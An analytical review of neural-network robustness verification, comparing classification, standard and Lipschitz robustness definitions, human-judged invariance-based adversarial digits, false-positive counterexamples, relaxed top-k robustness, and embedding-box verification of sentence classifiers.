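These examples use probabilities, but the verified networks output raw scores. If a softmax converts two raw scores into probabilities, 51% corresponds to a gap of 0.04 between the scores, and 91% to a gap of 2.31. Confidence can therefore rise from 51% to 91% if each score moves by only about 1.14, in opposite directions. SR with δ = 10 allows this jump, which was supposed to show its advantage over CR, though SR with δ = 1 would rule it out.

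SR on raw scores also depends on their scale. Suppose we divide all of a network's scores by 20. Every image keeps its label, so the CR verdicts stay the same. But the scores now lie between −5 and 5, so none can move by more than 10, and SR holds for every image.

Training that penalises score changes favours shrinking the scores in this way. On Fashion, it must have done more than shrink the scores, or at least made the network easier to verify, because shrinking alone would not have raised CR from 1.5% to 34%. On traffic signs, CR rose only from 0.5% to 4.5%, so smaller scores could account for much of the 97% on SR.

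### The column of zeros

Casadio and colleagues write that none of their networks satisfied LR for any image, which suggests that Marabou found counterexamples. They also write that LR is "not yet feasible" for solvers such as Marabou, which suggests that it ran out of time. They don't give separate counts of falsified and unresolved queries.

LR was probably false for most of the networks. If a score moves by more than 10 within a distance of 0.1, the ratio of score change to distance is above 100, so every counterexample to the SR condition is also a counterexample to the LR condition. The baseline and SCR-trained networks failed SR on nearly every image. Attacks on the 100-neuron versions also suggest that LR was mostly false, since only networks trained for LR showed any resistance when a violation of LR counted as a successful attack.

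The zeros for the LR-trained networks are harder to explain. These networks passed SR almost everywhere, and the larger Fashion version withstood some of the LR attacks, so one might expect at least a few of the 200 images to be verified. Timeouts are one possible cause.

The column of zeros could also come from how the query expresses the inequality. A violation of LR requires the output change to be greater than L times the input change, but query formats often allow only "at least". At the unperturbed image, both changes are zero, so with "at least" that image counts as a violation for every network and every L. This would produce the same column of zeros, but the published results don't show whether it happened.

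The same group later trained a small controller for LR in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025), but could not include the input distance in their query to Marabou. They instead checked a fixed limit on the output change, which is a form of SR. Their limit was L/ε, whereas LR implies a limit of εL. At ε = 0.001, theirs is a million times looser.

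Even so, some of their queries timed out on networks with only 11 hidden neurons. Where they could compare the two kinds of training, the benefit was much smaller than in the 2022 table. For example, at ε = 0.001 and the strictest L, training for LR raised the verified share from 17.0% to 23.9%.

Wurm proved that LR is no harder to decide than CR or SR in the worst case. With the state of every ReLU fixed, an input violates LR if some score changes by more than L times the change in every pixel. For a 784-pixel image, checking one score for change in one direction takes 1,568 linear inequalities, each involving a pixel and the score. The difficulty seems to be getting a tool to accept these mixed constraints and solve them in time.

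Reporting the smallest L that a verifier can prove at each image would be more useful than reporting a pass rate of zero at L = 10.

### Attacks and random samples

Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measurements of the same property. Constraint satisfaction, which the table reports, is the share of images for which the property holds throughout the ball. Constraint security is the share of images for which an attack finds no violation. Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly drawn perturbations that satisfy the property.

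For a given network and set of images, the true share of robust images lies between the share that a sound verifier proves robust and the share that survives an attack. If these shares are far apart, either the attack is weak or the verifier leaves many queries unresolved. The published numbers can't be compared directly in this way because the attack experiments used the larger networks.

With random sampling, 100% of samples satisfied SR and over 98% satisfied SCR. Casadio and colleagues call this performance deceptive and don't discuss it in detail.

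A rough calculation shows why sampling misses so many violations. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, all with weights of the same size, and the worst perturbation in the ball changes it by 100. That perturbation shifts every pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction. In a random perturbation, some pixels raise the score and others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by only about 2. A change of more than 10, enough to violate SR, occurs about once in a million samples. A tester who draws a few thousand samples will probably find no violation, even though the worst change is ten times the limit.

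Flinkow and colleagues got a similar result with a stricter limit. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. With ordinary training, 85.64% of random samples satisfied the property, but only 0.49% of attacked images did. Training with DL2 raised the share of attacked images that satisfied it to 92.38% and lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. A penalty based on fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, did about as well against attacks, but accuracy dropped to 86.27%. Flinkow and colleagues tested the networks with attacks and did not use a verifier. They acknowledge that training with such penalties provides almost no formal guarantee.

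Casadio and colleagues define PGD as an attack that increases the ordinary loss, whichever robustness definition they are testing. It therefore searches for images that make the network less confident in the correct class. It would tend to miss a violation of SR in which confidence jumps from 51% to 91%, so the attack results in the 2022 experiments probably overstate the networks' robustness under SR and LR.

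With that reservation, the networks trained for LR resisted both SR and LR attacks better than the networks trained for SR. Training for SCR didn't help against SR attacks or vice versa, which is consistent with the fact that neither definition implies the other.

SCR is supposed to be a stronger version of CR, yet training for SCR raised verified CR on Fashion by only one image, from 1.5% to 2.0%. Training for LR raised it to 34%. Casadio and colleagues say that their theory neither predicts nor contradicts this. The output scale may be part of the reason. If the training applied the threshold of 0.52 to raw scores, where SCR doesn't guarantee the label, the requirement was very easy to meet.

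Casadio and colleagues also tested two common training methods that don't use a logical penalty. Adversarial training, which computes the ordinary loss on attacked images, gave the best protection against SR and SCR attacks. It also reduced accuracy the most, from 92.4% to 83.5% on traffic signs. Training for LR gave the second-best protection against these attacks and raised accuracy on traffic signs slightly, to 93.1%.

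The other method, data augmentation, adds randomly or adversarially perturbed copies of the images to the training set. They used it as a substitute for training on CR. It made the small networks less robust than the baseline, but it improved the robustness of an 18-layer convolutional network, though less than the other methods did.

### The advice to avoid label-based definitions

Casadio and colleagues advise against CR and SCR, mainly because of the blurred digit and the contradictory requirements near a boundary between classes. They recommend training for LR to verify SR instead. They accept that the contradictions are rarely a problem in practice, because most datasets give each image one definite label.

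They also concede that CR is the easiest definition to interpret, because its only parameter is ε, and that LR is the hardest. For digit images, they ask what it would mean for the output probabilities to change at most twice as much as the pixels.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) take the opposite view in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, objecting that a small change in the scores can still change the class. They call conditions on output values "uninteresting" for classifiers. They criticize the global definition that Katz and colleagues used and don't discuss the 2022 experiments, but the objection also applies to local SR.

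The table partly supports their objection. An engineer who needs stable labels and learns that the LR-trained Fashion network is "100% robust" has no proof of a stable, correct label for 132 of the 200 images. Anyone who followed the advice and left out the CR check would not know this. Still, "uninteresting" is too strong. If a system sends every image with a confidence below 80% to a person, a change in the scores can affect whether an image is sent, even when its label stays the same.

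The argument from contradictions also seems better suited to training than to verification. During training, contradictory conditions push the network toward incompatible outputs and can reduce accuracy. During verification, a CR failure near a class boundary correctly shows that the label changes there. Deciding whether it should change there requires an oracle, which neither CR nor SR provides.

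Three years after the advice, Flinkow and colleagues, who include two authors of the 2022 paper, observed that most verification work still checked CR.

Score-based conditions can also be used to prove label-based ones. Brau and colleagues survey networks designed to control the Lipschitz constant of the scores. Such a network can return a certificate with each prediction, giving a radius within which the label cannot change, without a separate run of a verifier. By the same reasoning, passing the 2022 LR check with L = 10 would prove that the label is constant throughout the ball for any image whose highest score leads the next by more than 2. Passing the 2022 SR check with δ = 10 would prove this only if the lead is more than 20.

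## Digit classifiers whose verdicts people dispute

For handwritten digits, the oracle can be a group of people, since almost anyone can say which digit an image shows. People whom researchers asked disputed some verdicts of robustness and some of non-robustness. Some balls in which a network provably keeps its label contain images that people read as another digit, and people find the network's new label reasonable for some of the counterexamples that verifiers return.

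### A certified network and altered digits

In 2019 Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network and proved that, for 87% of the test images, it gives the dataset's label everywhere in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 around the image. This radius is very large, eighty times the ε in the Vehicle tutorial.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched such balls for images that show a different digit. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example if the network still gives it the original label. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the network changes its label even though the digit is the same. A CR query can find only sensitivity-based examples.

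The researchers altered test images with an algorithm and by hand. The algorithm doesn't use the network under attack. Given a test image and a target digit (for a 1, for example, always a 7 or a 4), it rotates training images of the target digit by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears and resizes them, and picks the version closest to the test image. It then changes the test image's pixel values toward that version, each by at most the allowed radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, trying to turn each into another digit, in a pixel editor that kept the changes within the radius.

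Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label and that label differed from the dataset's. Everyone gave the same label for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The table gives the share of alterations that succeeded.

| Radius | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
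|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 70% rule is cautious. If half the people read an image as a 3 and half as an 8, the alteration counts as a failure, even though "3" is no longer clearly right. Such cases may be common. In a companion experiment that limited the number of altered pixels instead of the size of each change, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement. These counts add up to 107, but there were only 100 images, so at least one is wrong.

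The certified network gave the dataset's label on 96% of the algorithm's 100 images at radius 0.4, in line with the proof. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made ones.

These percentages follow almost entirely from the table. If a network never changes its label, that label matches people's exactly when they haven't changed theirs, which is 63% of the time for the algorithm's images and 12% for the hand-made ones. Any other network with the same certificate would have scored about the same. The 12% therefore measures how easily a person can redraw a digit within a radius of 0.4. It doesn't measure how common such images are in the ball, since someone drew these on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the assumption that every image in the ball still shows the original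 digit is false.

Robustness training seems to make networks agree with people less often. On the altered images that people saw as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time at radius 0.3 and 51% at radius 0.4. A network trained against PGD attacks of radius 0.3 agreed on none of the images at that radius. The comparison at 0.3 probably rests on a few dozen images, but a broader experiment had a similar result. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even training with radii below 0.1 led to less agreement than no robustness training.

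The same five researchers had described the problem a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). Their example is a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Few perturbations push a pixel across the threshold of 0.5, so the network is very robust. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4, rounding deletes the strokes, and the rest of the network receives the original 1. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image "7" satisfies CR at every radius.

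### Why another radius does not solve the problem

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius, whether 0.4 or smaller, avoids both kinds of failure if distance and meaning are misaligned. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distances are far from meeting this condition. In one of their examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes a photograph by the same Euclidean distance as adding faint random noise that nobody would notice.

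Suppose the nearest image of another digit to a certain 3 is an 8 at ℓ∞ distance 0.35. Shifting the 3 sideways by a few pixels leaves it a 3, but some pixels change from black to white, so its distance from the original is close to 1. If verification covers a ball of radius ε below 0.35 around the original, the ball contains no 8, but a network can pass and still misread the shifted 3, which lies outside the ball. Once ε reaches 0.35, the ball contains the 8, and every network that passes with the label "3" mislabels that 8 as a 3.

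The larger radius is worse because it makes an error certain, whereas the smaller one only makes an error possible, and a user can check shifted digits with a separate query. The argument therefore seems to me to support combining small balls with other regions more than abandoning balls. Even then, the distance to the nearest image of another digit varies between images, so a single ε for a whole test set will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

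Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance to use instead is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each digit and always label a new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

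Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how a network can ignore such large changes and still read ordinary digits well. The correct label is the sign of one feature, whose value is 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is 1 or −1 and, in the curated data, nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on the test set, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its output. But a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can change the correct label. MNIST may contain such features. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in the dataset, though people don't recognise an 8 that way.

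Later work has reduced the conflict but not removed it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested new networks on the hand-made images from 2020. Training against PGD attacks of radius 0.3 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both PGD images and altered digits gave 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement.

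The attack algorithm is also a poor source of labels. Retraining an ordinary network on 500 altered images with the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. Accuracy fell only to 95.0% when ten people labelled the same kind of images.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that do not change the label a network assigns, and describes it as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

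### Counterexamples that people accept

People can also agree with the network's label on an image that a verifier reports as a counterexample. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show an MNIST image labelled 0 that also looks like a 6. A verifier returns "falsified" because it finds a nearby image that the network labels 6. They call such a counterexample a false positive because an oracle would accept the network's label. Their oracle may give an image several labels, here both 0 and 6.

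They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, each at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Asking people about thousands of counterexamples was impractical, so they used an ensemble of other classifiers instead. On MNIST the ensemble has nine members and accepts a label if at least three give it. On CIFAR-10 it has thirteen members and the threshold is four. If no label reaches the threshold, they lower it.

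Under the usual definition, α,β-CROWN found 3,320 counterexamples on the MNIST networks, and the ensemble accepted the network's label for 190 of them, or 5.7%. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 75 of 2,231, or 3.4%. Afzal and colleagues report 6.9% and 1.95%, but those rates cover only the first network in each table at ε = 0.03.

They then changed the definition so that a network passes if every label it gives within the ball is one of those the ensemble gives to the image at the centre. The ensemble runs once, before verification, and the verifier receives a fixed list of allowed labels. For true-label robustness, the list would have to change with the correct label of each input in the ball. With this ensemble as the oracle, every query would then have to encode nine more networks.

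The table shows how many MNIST queries α,β-CROWN verified under each definition.

| Network | ε | Usual definition | Ensemble's labels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 294 | 307 |
| 2 layers | 0.05 | 96 | 103 |
| 4 layers | 0.03 | 518 | 551 |
| 4 layers | 0.05 | 160 | 174 |
| 6 layers | 0.03 | 402 | 431 |
| 6 layers | 0.05 | 102 | 116 |
| Total | | 1,572 | 1,682 |

Both columns use the same networks, radii and verifier, but the increase of 110 verified cases doesn't reflect the change of definition alone, because the number of queries also rose. The verified, falsified and unresolved cases add up to 5,518 under the usual definition and 5,672 under the new one. This is probably because the usual run left out images that the network misclassified, while the new run included some of them because the ensemble accepted the network's label. As a share of all queries, verified cases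 rose only from 28.5% to 29.7%.

The two-layer network allows a cleaner comparison because it has 1,986 queries in both runs. Verified cases rose from 390 to 410, falsified cases fell by 20, and the number of timeouts didn't change.

This is a small change given how many counterexamples were in dispute. The ensemble had accepted the two-layer network's label on 97 of them, nearly five times the number of verdicts that changed. In most of these cases the verifier seems to have found another counterexample once the disputed label was excluded. Afzal and colleagues show an image that could be a 9 or a 4. The first counterexample is a poor one because the network's label for it, "4", is defensible, but a second search finds a nearby image that the network labels "8", which is a real failure.

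### Whether other networks can replace people

Afzal and colleagues checked the ensemble's decisions by hand for the 695 counterexamples found on the two-layer network at ε = 0.03. The ensemble had accepted the network's label for 48 of them, and the researchers disagreed with 13 of those decisions. It had rejected the label for the other 647, and the researchers would have accepted it for 44 of those. By their judgement, 35 + 44 = 79 counterexamples (11.4%) were false positives. The paper reports 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for genuine counterexamples matches 11.4%. The same calculation for the first CIFAR-10 network gives 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

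The ensemble matched the researchers' verdicts on 92% of the MNIST counterexamples, but a program that always rejected the network's label would have matched 89%. The researchers accepted the network's label in 79 cases, and the ensemble found only 35 of them. On CIFAR-10 it found 8 of 35 such cases. An ensemble like this can pick out some candidates for people to review, but its count of false positives is likely to be far too low.

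The members of the ensemble are neural networks trained on the same dataset as the network under test. A perturbation that fools one network often fools others, so several members could make the same mistake. Six of the nine MNIST members had also received some form of robustness training, which made networks' labels match people's less often in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues. I therefore expect such an ensemble to be especially bad at detecting cases where a perturbation has changed the digit but not the tested network's label.

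The human check is also limited because Afzal and colleagues judged the images themselves and state no rule for borderline cases. The 2020 study, by contrast, used forty judges and the 70% rule.

### Definitions that allow several labels

The idea of accepting more than one label is older than the ensemble. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, apply it to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with one label each. An image of a road through a field may be labeled "highway" although "annual crop" would be just as true, so it makes little sense to require a network to separate the two labels by a wide margin.

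Top-k robustness requires that the k highest-scoring classes stay the same throughout the ball, in any order. For k = 1 it is the same as CR, but for k = 2 it is not weaker than CR. Suppose a network gives an image the scores 5 for "7", 2 for "1" and 1.9 for "8", and that each score can move by up to 0.5 within the ball. Then "7" stays first, but "8" may overtake "1", so the network could be top-1 robust without being top-2 robust.

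Relaxed top-k robustness requires the network to be top-k robust for at least one k up to a chosen limit K. Affinity robustness adds the condition that the top classes all belong to one group of classes that the user allows the network to confuse, such as "highway" and "river".

Leino and Fredrikson's formulas are slightly weaker than this description because k may differ between perturbed inputs. For example, a classifier may rank the digits as 4, 9, 7 at the centre, as 4, 7, 9 on one perturbed image, and as 9, 4, 7 on another. The first perturbed image has the same top class as the centre, and the second has the same top two classes in a different order, so no single k up to 2 works for both. This case satisfies the formula for K = 2 but not the verbal definition. Leino and Fredrikson's certificates prove the stronger, verbal version.

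The networks were trained to return a certificate with each answer, or abstain if they can't certify one. The table gives the share of EuroSAT test images for which the certified set of classes included the correct one.

| Definition | Certified and correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| CR | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Affinity: highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| Affinity: also the two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% |
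| Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |

Each row describes a different network, trained for its own definition, and a set of three classes is more likely to include the correct one than a single class is. Both differences contribute to these gains, so the last row doesn't show that its network is more robust. The experiment does support the diagnosis of the problem. The network trained for CR abstained on 39% of highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those, often with a set such as "highway" and "annual crop" that matches what the image shows.

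Afzal and colleagues note that neither their definition nor affinity robustness implies the other. Suppose the labels 1 and 7 are acceptable, and the network ranks the digits 7, 1, 8 at the centre and 1, 8, 7 on a perturbed image. The network passes their test because 1 is an acceptable label. It fails affinity robustness with the group {1, 7} because neither the top class nor the top two match those at the centre. Conversely, suppose the user groups 4 with 9, but the ensemble accepts only 4 for an image. If 4 and 9 swap places somewhere in the ball but stay the top two throughout, the network passes affinity robustness and fails their test.

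### How far the definitions can diverge

No formula gives the correct label of a handwritten digit, so theorists study simpler tasks. In one studied by Diochnos and colleagues, the inputs are random bits, and the learned rule and the correct rule each have a set of bits that must all be 1 for the rule to answer "yes". An attacker flips bits until the learned rule's answer differs from a reference answer, and the average number of flips depends on which reference is used.

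| Reference answer | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| The learned rule's answer to the original input | a/2 + 2⁻ᵃ |
| The correct label of the original input | between a/4 and a + 1/2 |
| The correct label of the altered input | between m/16 and m + 1, where m is the smaller of a and b |

The formula in the first row is easy to derive. On a random input about half of the a bits are 0, and the attacker has to flip all of those to get a "yes". If all a bits are already 1, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵃ, a single flip gives a "no". The bounds in the first two rows depend only on the learned rule, while the last row also takes the correct rule into account, which is why a needlessly long rule gains nothing there. (If the two rules are identical, no number of flips produces an error and the robustness is infinite.)

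An ordinary learning algorithm can produce this gap by itself. Diochnos and colleagues tested one that starts with a rule requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a "yes" example has a 0 in that position. If the correct rule checks 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so the training data contain none and the algorithm never drops a bit. The resulting rule is right on nearly every random input. From a random input, it takes about 50 bit flips to change the rule's answer, but only about 10 to reach an input on which the rule is wrong.

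They also prove a limit for random bits that holds for every task and every classifier. When the number of bits n is large and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker needs at most about 1.17√n bit flips on average to reach an error, or about 117 flips for 10,000 bits. The result doesn't carry over directly to photographs, since an image made of random bits is noise.

Definitions that require a constant label have the opposite defect, since a perfect classifier can violate them, as in the odd-or-even example. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calculates how often this happens for "all bits are 1" rules. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when three particular bits are all 1. Flipping one bit can change the correct answer if all three bits are 1 or if exactly one of them is 0. These cases cover 4 of the 8 combinations, so the correct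 rule fails on half of all inputs. For k bits the share is (k + 1)/2ᵏ.

A rule that always answers "no" never changes its answer, and that answer differs from the original input's correct label only when all three bits are 1, which is one input in eight. If a training method only minimised failures under this definition, it would select this constant rule, with 12.5% failures, over the correct one, with 50%.

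A correct rule is always robust under the true-label definition, but data alone may not be enough to achieve this robustness. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a task in which the first two bits are always equal in the data and the correct rule copies one of them, so no number of examples can show which one. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the candidate rules disagree, and a learner that picked the wrong one makes a mistake. In the artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues, the classifier that relied on the tidier feature fails for the same reason.

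### Do small changes alter the correct class?

A reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues objected that their definition differs from the others only when a small change can alter the correct class. The reviewer wrote that research on adversarial examples usually concerns perturbations that leave the correct class unchanged. The logic is sound, provided the classifier is right about the original input. The objection's practical importance depends on the radii that researchers use.

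The assumption that perturbations within the radius preserve the correct label fails for MNIST at radii of 0.3 and 0.4, as the human labels from 2020 show. It is much stronger at the radii of 0.03 and 0.05 that Afzal and colleagues took from the verification competition, since a 3% change in brightness is very unlikely to turn a clear 0 into a 6. The disputed counterexamples they show come from images that were already ambiguous, and the dispute arises because the dataset records one label where two would be fair.

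The same reviewer raised a related problem with true-label robustness. If the correct label of an input is uncertain, even the best possible classifier will sometimes disagree with the recorded labels. Yet if we treat that classifier's answers as correct, its risk under the true-label definition is zero, lower than its ordinary error rate. A list of acceptable labels seems more natural for ambiguous images than a single "correct" label, whichever input that label comes from.

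Photographs can change class too, although Gourdeau gives CIFAR-10 as a dataset whose classes are generally well separated, since nobody confuses a boat with a dog, whereas in MNIST a 3 easily becomes an 8. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found many changes of class on CIFAR-10 at its standard radius of 8/255, about 0.03. They attacked their most robust network on all 10,000 test images, and the attack succeeded on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled the attacked versions.

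They classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their recorded class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the recorded class, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, roughly 280, most labellers gave the same "wrong" label as the network. These images count as counterexamples even though people agree with the network, and they lie within a radius that researchers usually treat as harmless. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, with no change to the network.

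The study is small, and the labellers knew what it was about. Their scores also imply that people misread at least a tenth of the unaltered originals, so the attack did not cause all 727 cases. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robustly trained networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The reviewer's objection may therefore hold for an ordinary network but not for a robust one at the same radius.

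A perturbation can be visible without changing the class. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted perturbed images over 80% of the time at a perturbation size of 8/255, but they were judging whether the image had been tampered with, not what it showed. An experiment to test whether the correct label stays the same has to ask people for the label.

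The assumption looks even weaker for text. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) includes a small human check of attacks on a classifier of financial news sentences. The original correct label still applied to only 59% of the sentences reworded by the new attack and 50% of those reworded by an established one.

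## Sentence classifiers checked on balls and on regions of similar meaning

Anyone verifying a sentence classifier must first decide which sentences count as close to each other. Making an image's pixels slightly brighter or darker changes the image only a little. Sentences have no comparable small change, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it.

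In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) compare several ways of deciding this. They study two classifiers meant to screen what users type to a chatbot. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which some new laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Missing one of these questions is worse than a false alarm, so they verify only regions around the questions that a classifier must catch.

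### From sentences to points

A verifier needs numbers, so a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. In the main experiments, each embedding has 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the embeddings into two classes. This network labels 93.6% of the test sentences correctly on the robot dataset and 94.5% on the medical one. The verifier checks only the small network, not the language model.

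Any list of pixel values between 0 and 1 is an image, even if it looks like noise, but most lists of 30 numbers are not the embedding of any sentence. Sentences are discrete, so their embeddings are isolated points, and a ball around one may contain no others. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for cases where a language model places sentences with different meanings close together.

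The gap makes a "falsified" verdict less informative than it is for images. The verifier returns a list of numbers that the network mislabels, but nobody can turn that list back into a sentence, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The gap doesn't weaken a "verified" verdict, which covers every sentence whose embedding falls inside the region.

### Boxes around rephrasings

Casadio and colleagues replace the ball with a box that encloses several versions of a sentence. They start with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and make six variants through changes such as deleting a word, repeating one or changing the word order. They embed all seven sentences and record the smallest and largest value of each of the 30 numbers in the embedding. These limits define the box, and the verifier checks whether the network recognises every point in it as a robot question.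 Other boxes enclose versions with typing errors, or rewordings by Polyjuice, a language model trained to rewrite sentences.

A box also contains a lot of space between and around the rephrasings. Their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, would include less of it, but the work of computing the hull grows as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions. For seven rephrasings in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion.

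Rotation tightens the box with less computation. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and four versions of a sentence lay at (0, 0), (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3). An upright box around them is 3 by 3, with an area of 9. The points lie almost on a diagonal, so a box tilted by 45 degrees needs to be only 4.24 long and 0.14 wide, with an area of 0.6. The team uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to find the directions in which the points vary most. They then rotate the data so that those directions line up with the axes, and the verifier still receives an ordinary upright box.

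The rotation is probably fitted to the whole dataset rather than to each sentence. Seven points can't span 30 dimensions, so a box aligned to them alone would have zero width in at least 23 directions and therefore zero volume, but the published volumes are above zero.

### Small balls, large balls and boxes

The table compares three kinds of region for the same network, trained without robust training. The balls use the ℓ∞ distance. Coverage is the share of automatically altered questions (144,500 for the robot dataset and 11,209 for the medical one) whose embeddings fall inside at least one region, whether or not that region is verified. The last column multiplies coverage by the share of regions verified to estimate the share of altered questions that have a guarantee. This estimate assumes that verified regions contain as many altered questions as other regions do, and it ignores overlaps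 between regions.

| Questions | Region | Verified | Coverage | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ball, radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 1.7% |
| Robot | ball, radius 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Robot | box around word changes | 11.7% | 47.7% | 5.6% |
| Medical | ball, radius 0.005 | 97.9% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Medical | ball, radius 0.05 | 38.0% | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Medical | box around rewordings | 61.6% | 28.7% | 17.7% |

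The small balls have the highest share verified, but the 989 small balls around medical questions contain only 10 of the 11,209 altered questions. An embedding falls inside a ball only if all 30 of its numbers stay within the radius. Even if each number did so 88% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 would do so only about 2% of the time.

The same tightness makes small balls easy to verify, because the scores barely change inside them. A ball fails if the network mislabels its centre, so the share verified can't exceed the network's accuracy on the centres. Accuracy on all training sentences, in both classes, is 93.9% for the robot dataset and 96.3% for the medical one. The results for small balls are close to these figures, so they add little to an ordinary accuracy test.

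Most of the gain in coverage comes from the size of the regions. The large balls have sides ten times as long as the small ones, so their volume is 10³⁰ times as large. On robot questions, this increase in size raises coverage by 36.5 percentage points. The word boxes add another 9.2 points at almost the same average volume as the large balls, so size accounts for about 80% of the total gain. On medical questions, it accounts for 99%.

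The region's shape affects verification more. On robot questions, replacing balls with boxes of about the same volume raises the share verified from 1.8% to 11.7%. On medical questions, the share rises from 38.0% to 61.6%, even though the average box has 200 times the volume of a large ball. In 30 dimensions, a box needs sides only 19% longer to have 200 times the volume. A ball extends equally in every direction, including toward the other class, whereas a box extends only as far as the rephrasings do.

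The measured size of this advantage also depends on the verifier. The table gives results from ERAN, an incomplete verifier, for the small balls and from Marabou, a complete one, for the rest. With ERAN, the medical share rises from 5.0% for large balls to 50.1% for boxes, a gap of 45 points. With Marabou, the gap is 24 points, so ERAN's looser bounds account for nearly half of the apparent benefit of meaning-based regions in its results.

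Four verifiers checked the same medical boxes on another network, trained to resist attacks inside the boxes. CORA verified 29.1% of them, ERAN 57.4%, Marabou 82.2% and α,β-CROWN 88.4%. The definition, the regions and the network were the same for all four. Training against attacks had raised Marabou's share from 61.6% to 82.2%. Simply adding altered sentences to the training data lowered it to 38.2%.

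### Which sentences count as unseen

Casadio and colleagues describe the altered questions as unseen, but a program made them from the training sentences at the centres of the regions. Some changes, such as putting a verb in the past tense, always give the same result, so a few of the altered questions may repeat sentences already used to define a box.

A later experiment counts only questions inside verified boxes. Each box encloses an original question and up to 16 alterations, five of them rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna. For the network without robust training, verification succeeded on 58.7% of the medical boxes, and those boxes contained 58.8% of the altered questions. With robust training, the figures were 70.6% and 70.1%.

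The close match suggests that the team tested the boxes on the same sentences they had used to build them. The test set has 15,530 altered medical questions, exactly the number the study lists as candidates for building the boxes. Each box contains all the sentences that define it, so the share of sentences inside verified boxes would then have to roughly match the share of boxes verified.

A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. The team discarded alterations whose embeddings pointed in a rather different direction from the original's and built smaller boxes around the remaining 96.2%. Marabou verified 73.5% of these boxes. If the boxes mostly contain their own defining sentences, the verified ones should cover about 0.962 × 73.5%, or 70.7%, of the full set of alterations, which is close to the reported 70.6%.

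Coverage of new rephrasings could be much lower. If 18 rephrasings come from the same distribution, the last one has a 16 in 18 chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the other 17 in any given direction. For 30 independent directions, the chance of falling inside the box is about 3%. The directions in real embeddings are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but it could still be far below 100%. A fairer test would count how many of the datasets' held-out test questions fall inside verified boxes.

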